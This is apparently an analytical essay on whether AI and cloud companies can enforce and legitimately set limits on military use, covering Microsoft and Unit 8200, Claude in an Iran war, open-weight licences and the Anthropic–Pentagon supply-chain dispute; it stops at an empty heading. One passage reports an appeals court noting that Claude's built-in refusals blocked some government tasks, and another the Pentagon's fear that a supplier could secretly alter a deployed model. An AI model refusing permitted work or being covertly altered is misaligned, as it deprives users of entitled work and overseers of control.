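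Unit 8200 appears to have moved its surveillance data out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, some seven weeks before Microsoft announced the cut-off. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* puts the archive at as much as 8,000 terabytes. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon Web Services. CBS News reported that neither the Israeli military nor Amazon had answered The Guardian's questions about the plan. If the transfer went ahead, Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance without stopping it.

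The withdrawal may still have had a serious effect, though not entirely the one Microsoft intended. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* describes filings in the US prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, whom prosecutors accuse of taking part in the attack on Israel of 7 October 2023. Israel's security service, the Shin Bet, had given the FBI six recordings of phone conversations. It later told the FBI that Israeli authorities had been unable to reach the originals since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked the cloud services that held them. The defendant is using this to challenge the recordings, and the outlet knew of no ruling on his request. Earlier reports had described Unit 8200 as well prepared, with extra backups, but it seems not to have prevented this loss.

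Lawfare treats the Microsoft case as proof that private companies can hold "kill switches" over state surveillance programmes. That is true of services a company hosts, and it gives companies more power than most of their usage policies suggest. But Microsoft cut off only some services, and went on supplying the ministry with software, cloud services and AI, including translation.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether Microsoft disabled the right things, because it has published only a general account of what it found. In May 2026 the digital-rights organisation EFF joined Amnesty International and others in asking the company to release the findings. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* repeated the main conclusions and listed five improvements, including better review of national-security contracts before signing and an anonymous channel for employees' concerns.

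Microsoft is also reviewing how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States, but it gives few details. One difficulty is that an employee with a clearance may learn that a customer is breaking the company's rules and be forbidden by law to tell the company. OpenAI's cleared engineers could face the same conflict, and OpenAI has not explained how it would resolve it.

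### Claude in the Iran war

The war in Iran was a test of whether Anthropic could know how a military was using its model. On 27 February 2026, the day before the war began, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to stop using Claude within six months. In March, The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command was using Anthropic's models in the bombing campaign. The uses included "target identification", according to The Intercept's summary.

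This use did not necessarily break Anthropic's limits, which allowed Claude to help with targeting as long as people made the decisions. An investigator would need the prompts, Claude's answers, the changes officers made and the time they spent on each target to tell whether people did. None of this is public, and journalists disagree about whether Claude recommended targets or mainly connected other programs that did.

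An American airstrike on the first day of the war killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part, he said he did not know. This is consistent with the court's finding that Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts. If Anthropic's chief executive can't find out whether Claude was involved in a widely discussed strike, he is unlikely to learn that an obscure unit has let Claude choose targets on its own.

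There is no public evidence that anyone used Claude to run an autonomous weapon in Iran. This is only weak evidence that the restriction held, because the people best placed to notice a breach work on secret systems. Even if it did hold, that would not show that Anthropic's terms were the cause, because military leaders had their own reasons to keep a person in charge.

Anthropic could not have withdrawn Claude from the war even if it had objected, and President Trump had threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the transition. It may not have wanted to intervene anyway, since Amodei had said the day before Hegseth's order that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations.

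### Licences for open-weight models

With an open-weight model, a licence is almost the only means of enforcement left.

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had used an early Llama model to build ChatBIT, a military question-answering tool. Meta's Llama licence prohibited military use, and Meta replied that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its policy. But it could not take the model back, and suing a foreign army would have been hopeless. The case came to light only because the researchers had described their work in a paper. The paper doesn't prove that soldiers ever used the tool, though any who did would have had no reason to publish that.

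DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, also banned military use in the licences of its early models. But it released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that doesn't restrict use. The early ban would have been hard to enforce because a Chinese company is very unlikely to sue its own country's armed forces. DeepSeek also couldn't see what the Pentagon had downloaded, just as Meta couldn't see what the Academy had.

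Licences that ban military use have some effect on companies that worry about lawsuits. An American defence contractor's lawyers may forbid engineers to use a model whose licence excludes weapons, especially if a model with a more permissive licence is available. The ban then restrains the contractor but not the Chinese army, which is probably the opposite of what Meta intended. This could help explain why Meta opened Llama to US defence agencies and their contractors in the same month as the ChatBIT report, though Meta may have planned the change earlier.

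### How treaty verification differs

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors authority that an AI company lacks, and this difference probably matters more than any difference in technology. A state that joins the convention agrees in advance to report its production and admit inspectors, and it can't replace them with more lenient ones from another organisation. An AI company has to negotiate access with each customer, and a customer who finds the conditions too intrusive can buy from a competitor.

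But treaties are not always better at detecting a breach. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. Under the Geneva draft on autonomous weapons, each government would presumably carry out its own legal reviews and tests. A yearly inspection of a drone unit would also reveal far less than running a classifier on every request.

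A company's monitoring could help a public inspector, even if the company can't be trusted to police its own customer. Claude Gov already produces risk scores that Anthropic is not allowed to see. Congress could require the Pentagon to show such records to cleared inspectors who work for neither the Pentagon nor the company. The inspectors would still need the power to act on what they found, and the scores would not cover weapons that run on other software.

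### What an unenforceable term can still do

Defenders of company limits can reply that most people keep most contracts without being monitored. Military lawyers read the terms, officers generally follow their lawyers' advice, and a reluctant officer can cite a written prohibition. The Pentagon's behaviour supports this. Michael described Anthropic's terms as an attempt to gain an "operational veto", and officials spent months trying to remove restrictions that the company had no technical means of enforcing. They may have objected mainly to the principle, but they seem to have thought the restrictions would have some effect.

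The Microsoft case offers better support. Microsoft's terms of service prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, so The Guardian's report gave the company evidence of a possible breach and a reason to act. Without such a term, employees and investors could still have protested, but the company could have answered that the customer had done nothing wrong. Even when a company can't monitor compliance with a term, the term can become useful if a journalist or whistle-blower supplies the information.

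A company would find it hard to enforce contractual limits on a military in court. To win a lawsuit against the Pentagon, Anthropic would have to prove a breach from records that it can't see and that the government could try to keep secret. Even if it proved a breach, it might struggle to show a financial loss, since the Pentagon had paid for the model. Ending the contract is more practical, but it does not remove a model that already runs on the Pentagon's systems.

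Reputation deters a breach only if the public has a fair chance of hearing about it. Suppose a ministry thinks that a breach has a one-in-twenty chance of becoming public, and that exposure would mean six months of disruption while it changed supplier. The expected disruption is about nine days, which a commander in the middle of a war might readily accept. The threat of disruption was even weaker for the Pentagon, because it had already ordered the move to other suppliers by the time the first bombs fell on Iran.

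## Who is entitled to set the limits

Nobody elected the AI companies that set limits on a military, and that objection would apply even if they could enforce those limits perfectly. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth raised it in February 2026, when he wrote that the president and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives", as quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

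His complaint is about legitimacy, meaning the right to make decisions that others have reason to accept even when they dislike them. Legitimacy is different from legality. A shop may legally refuse to sell knives, but that doesn't entitle its owner to write the town's knife laws.

### Authorisation, procedure and results

In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two kinds of government legitimacy. A government has input legitimacy if its decisions follow from what citizens want, usually because they voted for the people who make them, and output legitimacy if its decisions solve citizens' problems. Scharpf was writing about the European Union, whose voters have only loose control over its institutions. Vivien Schmidt, another scholar of the EU, later added "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on whether officials work openly when making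 decisions, explain themselves and listen to the people they affect.

Legitimacy can come from authorisation, procedure or results. A central bank draws on all three. Nobody votes on interest rates, but an elected legislature gave the bank its job, the bank publishes its reasons, and people mostly tolerate its decisions while inflation stays low.

| | Authorisation by those governed | Fair and open procedure | Good results |
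|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Weak: the customer agrees to it, but citizens have no say | Weak: the company writes it alone or negotiates in private, and can revise its public rules at will | Mixed: quick and specific, but limited to one supplier and hard to enforce |
| Statute | Strong for the country's voters, absent for foreigners | Strong: public debate, recorded votes and courts, though secrecy hides much military use | Potentially good: binds the military whoever supplies it, but Congress has passed none specifically on autonomous weapons |
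| Treaty | Moderate: governments consent, including some that nobody elected | Moderate: states negotiate largely on the record, but under consensus one can block the rest | Potentially good: reaches several armies at once, but states have not agreed one |

A usage policy does worst on authorisation and procedure. The best argument for it is that it already exists, while the statute and the treaty are still proposals. A negotiated contract term does slightly better than a published policy, because an official who answers to elected leaders has signed it. The Pentagon agreed to Anthropic's two limits by contract, but later decided it wanted them removed.

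### The veto argument

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with President Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals case, while fifteen supported Anthropic. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, summarises AFPI's argument that decisions about war belong to officials who are accountable under the Constitution. On this view, a supplier that forbids a lawful military use holds a veto over those decisions. It therefore takes authority from the officials and puts national defence under what O'Neill calls a "private permission structure".

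Anthropic's CEO conceded in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the Department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". But this principle supports the Pentagon less than AFPI suggests. Under the US Constitution, the president commands the armed forces, while Congress declares war, funds it and makes rules for the military. A Pentagon lawyer who decides that a new weapon is lawful is several steps removed from voters, who also can't hold officials to account for uses they never hear about. If accountability is what matters, a law passed by Congress would be better than either Anthropic's limits or an "all lawful uses" clause.

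A refusal to sell may not amount to a veto. Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override a president's veto, but the Pentagon can usually respond to a supplier's refusal by using another company's product. Chatham House points out that a buyer who dislikes a contract can look for a better one. Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that he had "many other vendors to choose from" who would never hold "any veto power" over the Department. If he was right that other vendors were available, Anthropic didn't hold a veto either.

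According to DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement. Anthropic had forbidden both uses. Parnell still insisted that no company would dictate terms. An official may reasonably object to a restriction on something he has no plans to do, since plans change, but the objection is then about future freedom, not about any operation that Anthropic was blocking.

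Thayer (2026) makes a better version of the argument in AFPI's later statement, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he objects to a company that becomes "embedded in military systems" and then reserves a veto over lawful operations. By that stage the military has trained its staff on the product and connected other software to it, so it can't quickly switch to another.

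The concern about dependence is fair, but both limits were in Anthropic's terms for defence users from the start, before the military came to rely on Claude. Officials embedded the model anyway, and they were free to change their minds and look for a supplier with looser terms. Military contracts often contain restrictions that officers later regret. Manufacturers, for instance, have withheld the technical data that soldiers would need to repair their own equipment. Critics consider that a bad bargain, but few claim that the manufacturers seized the president's powers.

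The word "veto" fits restrictions built into the model better than it fits contract terms. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government on appeal and emphasised that Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written "constitution" of principles, and that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. An officer can break a contract term in an emergency and answer for it afterwards, but doesn't have that choice when the model refuses a request. Officials may also never have agreed to that particular refusal. However, the two limits in dispute were contractual.

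A supplier's refusal comes close to a veto only if the military can't replace the supplier in time. O'Neill and Thayer don't show that Anthropic was generally that hard to replace.

### Anthropic's reasons

Freedom of contract is the simplest defence of private limits. The Society for the Rule of Law quotes a brief arguing that Anthropic may configure its products as it likes for lawful uses, just as the Pentagon may decline to buy them. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, worries in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling weakens this freedom. The majority held that a supplier's motive was irrelevant to whether it posed a supply-chain risk. Judge Henderson objected in her dissent that any contractor willing and able to enforce its restrictions could then count as a risk if the Pentagon found those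 restrictions unreasonable.

Freedom of contract explains why Anthropic may say no, but it doesn't give Anthropic's opinions any authority. It also protects a company that refuses for a foolish reason. Governments deny this freedom to some businesses, such as railways that must carry anyone who pays. O'Neill comes close to suggesting the same for AI when she complains that Anthropic markets itself as indispensable and then sets conditions. Congress could treat AI developers like railways, but it would have to decide to do so.

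Anthropic also argued that it knew its product best. In a January 2026 email, Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", including their failures, and not from doubts about the Department's expertise. He added in a February statement that putting today's unreliable models in fully autonomous weapons would endanger American troops and civilians. Anthropic had offered to work with the Department on reliability, but the Department had not accepted. Even Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable".

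The developer knows things the military doesn't, such as how often the model misreads an instruction, but the military knows more about the battle. A weapon that picks the wrong target once in a hundred attacks would be intolerable in a city but might be acceptable against warships far from any other vessel. Anthropic's knowledge gives it a strong claim to warn the Pentagon and a good reason not to supply a product it thinks unsafe, but a weaker claim to make the final decision about how much risk the military should take.

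Reliability also explains only part of the policy. Anthropic mentioned one technical problem with surveillance, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, but its main fear was that Claude would be effective at surveillance. Amodei called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", which is a political judgement, and an AI company has no special expertise in making such judgements.

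As another reason to make that judgement anyway, he argued that where such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up with AI. His example was that the government can buy Americans' personal records without a warrant. Parnell said that mass surveillance was illegal, so the two men probably meant different things by the phrase.

Almost everyone thinks the law is out of date when it permits something they dislike, which is a problem for this argument. Amodei noted that members of both parties in Congress had already opposed the purchase of these records, so Congress knew about the practice and had not stopped it. That could be because of gridlock or because a majority was content with the law, and Anthropic is in no position to say which.

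Congress can correct a mistaken refusal more easily than a mistaken deployment. If Anthropic is too cautious, the Pentagon can hire a competitor, and Congress can change the law. If a government uses a model to profile its political opponents, the people who would have to correct the mistake may be among those it profiles. This seems to me the best reason to tolerate the surveillance limit while the law is unsettled. But it supports only a temporary limit, and it would be much weaker if Congress openly debated the practice and approved it.

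### Human rights duties and foreigners

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, go further than freedom of contract. Under them, a company should respect human rights even where national law requires less, and respect humanitarian law in armed conflict. It should look for harms that its products may contribute to, use its influence over customers to prevent them, and consider ending the relationship if that fails. The principles are not legally binding, but a company that follows them can't defend a sale merely by pointing out that the use was lawful, so it has a responsibility as well as a right to set limits.

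The principles also set standards for how a company makes decisions. *Anthropic's line in the sand* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, praises Anthropic's refusal but criticises the company for presenting its ethics as the values of its chief executive. It recommends a public human rights policy, regular checks for possible harm, openness, and a way to remedy harm. It also asks Anthropic to explain how the military used Claude in Iran, or to investigate and publish the findings. Anthropic could hardly do that, because it had agreed to a deployment in which it can't see the Pentagon's requests. A company that takes the principles seriously should probably have thought harder before accepting that arrangement.

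Anthropic's surveillance limit covers only Americans, even though human rights belong to everyone. Dorsey and colleagues note that the limit presumably leaves the US government free to use Claude for mass surveillance of other countries' citizens. Amodei's statement explicitly supports lawful foreign intelligence work.

Surveillance at home is more worrying for democracy because a government that watches its own voters can use what it learns against opponents and journalists, making itself harder to remove. That justifies a stricter rule for Americans, but not the lack of any rule for everyone else.

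The limit on autonomous warfare applies regardless of nationality. Foreign civilians may benefit from it most, since American forces mostly fight abroad. They had no say in Anthropic's terms, but they also don't elect the Congress that would pass an American statute. A treaty would at least give a government such as Iran's a voice, though that government might not represent Iranians who oppose it.

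### Starlink in Ukraine

People who admire Anthropic's refusal may feel differently about Elon Musk's. Ukraine's army came to depend on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's company SpaceX, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. That September, Ukraine planned to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with explosive drone boats that used Starlink. The service did not work there, and Musk refused an urgent request to switch it on. Walter Isaacson originally wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had ordered engineers to turn the service off, but later corrected this.

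Musk wrote that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". He feared that Russia might respond with nuclear weapons. Ukrainian officials replied that the ships he had spared later fired missiles at Ukrainian cities. Ukraine still attacked Sevastopol with drone boats the following month, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, though this doesn't prove that his fear was unreasonable.

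Freedom of contract applies to Musk's decision as much as to Anthropic's, and he too said he was trying to prevent a catastrophe. But his decision was much closer to a veto than anything Anthropic is known to have done. He was deciding about one attack, at short notice, for a customer with no comparable service to turn to. Ukrainian voters had not authorised him, and their government had no published procedure for challenging his decision.

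Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, wrote that Anthropic's exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". Commanders can plan around a rule they know in advance, but a supplier that decides whether to allow a single attack is taking part in command decisions.

Anthropic did not entirely separate setting limits on military use from taking part in operational decisions, because it reportedly offered to consider exceptions if officials called in real time. The Pentagon described this as an "approval role", although the district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in those decisions. The offer was presumably meant to help, but a supplier that considers exceptions during an operation has to judge that operation, so a fixed ban may interfere less with military command than a flexible one.

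### A sole supplier and a withdrawal in mid-operation

Hegseth's "many other vendors" were not available on every Pentagon system. Dorsey and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that Claude was then the only AI model on a number of classified systems. An officer who needed a model on one of those systems had no alternative at the time, so AFPI's complaint is stronger in those cases.

However, the Pentagon was partly responsible for this dependence, since it decides which models its classified systems may run and could have approved a second supplier before it needed one. It also matters whether a sole supplier stops an existing use or refuses a new one. Amodei said that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the two limits had not slowed the military's adoption of its models. Refusing a new use left the Pentagon with the capabilities it already had, but removing Claude from intelligence work would have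 taken away a tool analysts relied on.

Officials were especially worried that a company might withdraw mid-operation. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* cites reports that US forces used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and that a later question from Anthropic alarmed the Pentagon. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Cost of Conscience*, Anthropic replied that it had only discussed usage-policy questions with Palantir. The Congressional Research Service links the episode to the Pentagon's demand to allow "all lawful purposes", but the Pentagon first made that demand in autumn 2025, before the raid.

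The D.C. Circuit thought the episode had left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed, while the district court gave more weight to Amodei's assurance that he did not object. The Department's worry was understandable, but Anthropic's conduct did little to support it. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. In March he promised to provide models and engineers at nominal cost for as long as the move took and the government allowed.

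A company should probably have to make such a promise before it sets any limits on lawful military uses. If troops already depend on a product, its supplier should give them time to replace it. This requirement is harder to defend when a customer uses the product for serious abuses. Few people would have wanted Microsoft to keep storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls for six more months so that Unit 8200 could change providers smoothly.

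### A company with the wrong politics

Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". Suppose the owner of another AI developer opposed military aid to Ukraine and forbade the Pentagon to use the company's model to plan arms deliveries there. The use is lawful, Congress has paid for the weapons, and the owner sincerely believes the deliveries prolong the war. Many of Anthropic's supporters would call this outrageous interference in foreign policy.

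To be consistent, they should accept that this developer may refuse too, on the same conditions: it announces the limit before the contract, applies it to a kind of use rather than a single operation, and gives the customer time to find a replacement. They can still think the limit is a bad one and urge the Pentagon to buy elsewhere. Some of Anthropic's allies in the appeals case seem to have cared more about the right to refuse than about Anthropic's reasons for refusing. They included the American Civil Liberties Union, the Freedom Economy Business Association and a group of Catholic moral theologians, who probably disagree on most other issues.

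The comparison also shows that these conditions make a private limit tolerable to people who disagree with it, but don't make it wise. Whether the limit is wise depends on its results, which people will judge partly by their politics.

### What Americans told pollsters

Opinion surveys give some idea of whether the public accepts private limits. Morning Consult conducted its *Flash Survey* (2026) on these limits for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation two days before Hegseth's deadline. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) and Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) followed in March. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) and a Gallup survey described in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons* (2025) covered AI weapons themselves.

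| Survey | Sample | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult, 25 February 2026 | 1,976 adults | Whether AI companies may restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, or must give the military full access | 53% may restrict; 29% full access |
| Change Research, 8–12 March 2026 | 1,541 registered voters | What should happen if a company does not want the military to use its software for certain purposes | 42% company decides; 23% compromise; 17% military may use it anyway |
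| Demand Progress, 6–8 March 2026 | 1,251 likely voters | Whether the government should be able to compel unrestricted access | 53% no for military operations; 66% no for analysing Americans' personal data |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, 6–8 March 2026 | 2,200 adults | Whether decisions on lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment" | 75% agree; 11% disagree; 14% not sure |
| Gallup, in Axios, April–May 2025 | 3,128 adults | Whether they support developing AI-enabled weapons | 39% support; 48% oppose; support rises to 53% if another country is developing them |

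More Americans favoured private limits than opposed them, but the margin depended on the question. Support for letting the company decide was lower when Change Research also offered a compromise. When it described the actual dispute, 47% sided with Anthropic and 31% with Hegseth. The description said that Anthropic's rules were meant to prevent misuse, while Hegseth wanted companies to support national defence "without conditions". This wording may have helped Anthropic slightly. Opinion split sharply by party, with 78% of Democrats siding with Anthropic and 62% of Republicans with Hegseth.

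These opinions may not be very firm. In the Morning Consult survey, 56% of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute. The Gallup result suggests that a reminder of foreign competition could change many people's minds, although Gallup asked about building weapons, not about a supplier's right to refuse.

Wording also affected the answers about human control. Americans for Responsible Innovation separately asked whether AI weapons should "ever be allowed to decide on their own" to kill in war, and 29% agreed. Since 75% had agreed that human judgement should be involved, some people must have said yes to both. They may have been confused or thought, as the Pentagon's directive allows, that a commander can exercise judgement without approving each attack.

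Support for private limits also came with little trust in the companies. When Morning Consult asked whom people trusted most with decisions about AI, only 14% chose AI companies, the same share as chose the military, while 22% chose an independent scientific or ethics board. Many respondents apparently wanted somebody to restrain the military and accepted a company because it was available. Even a large majority in a poll would not authorise a company to set limits, because respondents can't vote Amodei out if they later dislike what he does. All of these surveys covered only Americans.

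### Making private limits more legitimate

Publishing the contracts would improve the procedure with little harm. Dorsey and colleagues recommend that contracts state clearly which military uses they permit and forbid, and how those uses will be overseen. If the public could read those clauses, journalists would not have to sue for them, and voters could check whether a company's "red line" was in the signed text. Some details should stay secret, such as which systems run a model and what it is good at. But an enemy would learn very little from knowing that a contract forbids autonomous warfare, and in Anthropic's case both sides announced it publicly.

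Outside review would help with decisions that can't be made public. Dorsey and colleagues want stronger legal reviews of AI weapons, and company governance that follows humanitarian and human rights law and extends to investors. IHRB suggests that companies join the Global Network Initiative, in which technology companies work with human rights groups and others on government demands. A review board would add little if the company could appoint and dismiss its members. A board whose members have security clearances, fixed terms and the right to publish their disagreements could at least show that a limit is more than the chief executive's opinion, though it would still not be answerable to voters.

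Congress could set the limits by law. In March, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, announced a bill that would require a human to decide "when and how" to launch autonomous weapons and would forbid the Pentagon to use AI for mass surveillance (Good Morning America, 2026). These requirements are close to Anthropic's, but they would apply whichever company supplied the model, and voters could punish the legislators who passed or blocked them.

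The bill's wording on weapons might be looser than Anthropic's. A person can decide when and how to launch a drone without choosing its target, so the radar-hunting drone from the earlier example might satisfy the bill's requirement. Congress is entitled to choose the looser rule. If it did, Anthropic could no longer say that the law did not address the question, but it could still decline to supply the drone.

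## How governments respond to a supplier that refuses

A government can respond to a supplier's refusal in several ways, from buying elsewhere to forcing the sale. Between 24 February and 5 March 2026, the US government used or threatened nearly all of them against Anthropic.

### From another vendor to compulsion

The mildest response is to choose another vendor, in which case the supplier loses only some business. The Israeli military seems to have done this in 2025, when it moved surveillance data off Microsoft's servers but kept buying other Microsoft services.

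A government can also put an "all lawful uses" clause into every contract. A company that insists on a usage restriction then loses the whole government market instead of one sale. But the rule is the same for everyone, and companies know it in advance.

A company excluded from procurement can't compete for government work. Under the usual US procedures for suspending or debarring a contractor, the company first gets notice and a chance to respond. An exclusion can also restrict what other contractors use to make their products. For example, a drone maker that writes its software with Claude would have to stop doing so for Pentagon orders, but could continue for other customers.

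A harsher measure is to make the AI company's other customers choose between it and the government. To keep its government contracts, a drone maker that uses Claude would have to drop it entirely, even in its payroll department.

Compulsion is usually considered the most severe response because it removes the company's ability to refuse. But it may hurt the company's finances less than a boycott, because a company forced to sell still gets paid.

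Not all of these measures are punishments. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that the Pentagon may pick its own AI vendor. She contrasted this with making a public example of a company, which works "by deterring third-party behavior". Her contrast suggests testing whether a measure would be worth taking if no other company heard about it. Replacing Claude with a model that has looser terms easily passes this test, while forbidding a contractor's payroll department to use Claude does not. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, drew a similar contrast between winding down a contract through ordinary channels and invoking a rarely used security statute.

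### From the autumn talks to the March designations

Until the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier. It had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, when Anthropic already had the two restrictions that were later disputed, its bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. In talks about GenAI.mil that autumn, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its usage restrictions, but not these two. From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

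On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials in a memorandum to include "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. Part of the section's heading read "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The memorandum turned a disagreement with one supplier into a general purchasing rule. The same month, Amodei published a long essay that called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies. Newspapers also began to report on the talks, though the private emails stayed polite.

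Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon or any other agency. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

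At 3:47 p.m. the next day, apparently more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Agencies that already depended on it, such as the Pentagon, had six months to stop. A little over an hour after his order, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Both men made their announcements on social media before the Pentagon had made the findings that the law requires.

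Civilian agencies obeyed within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, the Treasury removed it, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use it. State Department staff received an internal message telling them "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

Afterwards, Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. Anthropic received them on 4 March. Michael had emailed Amodei that morning about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

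### Essential and dangerous at once

Hegseth's threats to invoke the Defense Production Act against Anthropic and to designate it a supply-chain risk are hard to reconcile. The government uses the Act to obtain something the country needs, and the designation to keep out something that endangers it. Judge Lin thought that an official who really expected Anthropic to poison its models would not have proposed forcing it to supply them.

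The threats make more sense as pressure over a contract term than as protection against sabotage. Hegseth offered the two measures as alternatives, and Anthropic could apparently have avoided both by signing the contract, which a company planning to sabotage the Pentagon's systems would gladly have done. A government that depends on a supplier it distrusts might compel deliveries for six months while it looks for a replacement, and the Pentagon did keep using Claude during the removal period. That would explain using one measure after the other, but not presenting them as alternatives.

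It is also unclear whether the Defense Production Act would have worked. The Pentagon considered using it against two chemical companies in 1990 but never did. Those companies sold a standard chemical, whereas an order to Anthropic could have demanded either the existing Claude Gov models without the two contract terms or a new model trained to do work that Anthropic had ruled out. The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale", or if the order is for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have tried both arguments, but the rule about terms of sale was presumably written with prices and payment in mind, so a court might not have extended it to a ban on autonomous warfare.

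An order to train a new model would also have raised a constitutional problem. Özden argues in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (2026) that making a new Claude is a form of expression the government can't compel, because Anthropic trains Claude on a written set of values. Özden relies on *303 Creative*, a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. The argument applies only if the Pentagon needed a new model, and the existing one may have been enough if the limits were only contractual, as Judge Lin found.

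### Two statutes with similar wording

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Jones Walker, a law firm, describes the older one as a narrow defence statute and the other, passed in 2018, as a provision that applies across federal procurement. Challenges under the 2018 law must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic contested that designation there and the other in an ordinary civil suit in California.

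| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence law of 2011 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
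| What it covers | The Pentagon's national-security systems | Information technology that federal agencies buy |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Both laws require the government to find that excluding a supplier is necessary and that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. The "supply-chain risk" label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments (Croxton 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

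### The California judgment

Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled them unlawful on 27 August. Her main ground was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial reason for them. Much of the evidence came from Hegseth, who accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael, who wrote in a memorandum that the risk had increased because the company was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

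The government then had to show that it would have taken the same action if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Judge Lin was not persuaded. The two restrictions had been in force for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and the government argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. If that were true, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed the risk.

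She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process, because it gave the company no notice and no chance to object beforehand. A single conversation with the company could have corrected a mistake in Michael's memorandum, which assumed that Anthropic could access a deployed model and switch it off.

Judge Lin held that Anthropic was not the kind of risk Congress meant the statute to cover. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions had described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Judge Lin also held that § 3252 did not allow Hegseth to bar contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The government won on one claim, Anthropic's claim that the President had exceeded his powers. The judgment did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic.

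Thayer, who supported the government in the appeals case, agreed that invoking "national security" should not end judicial review. But he thought Judge Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a crucial vendor keeps control over lawful uses.

### The appeals ruling

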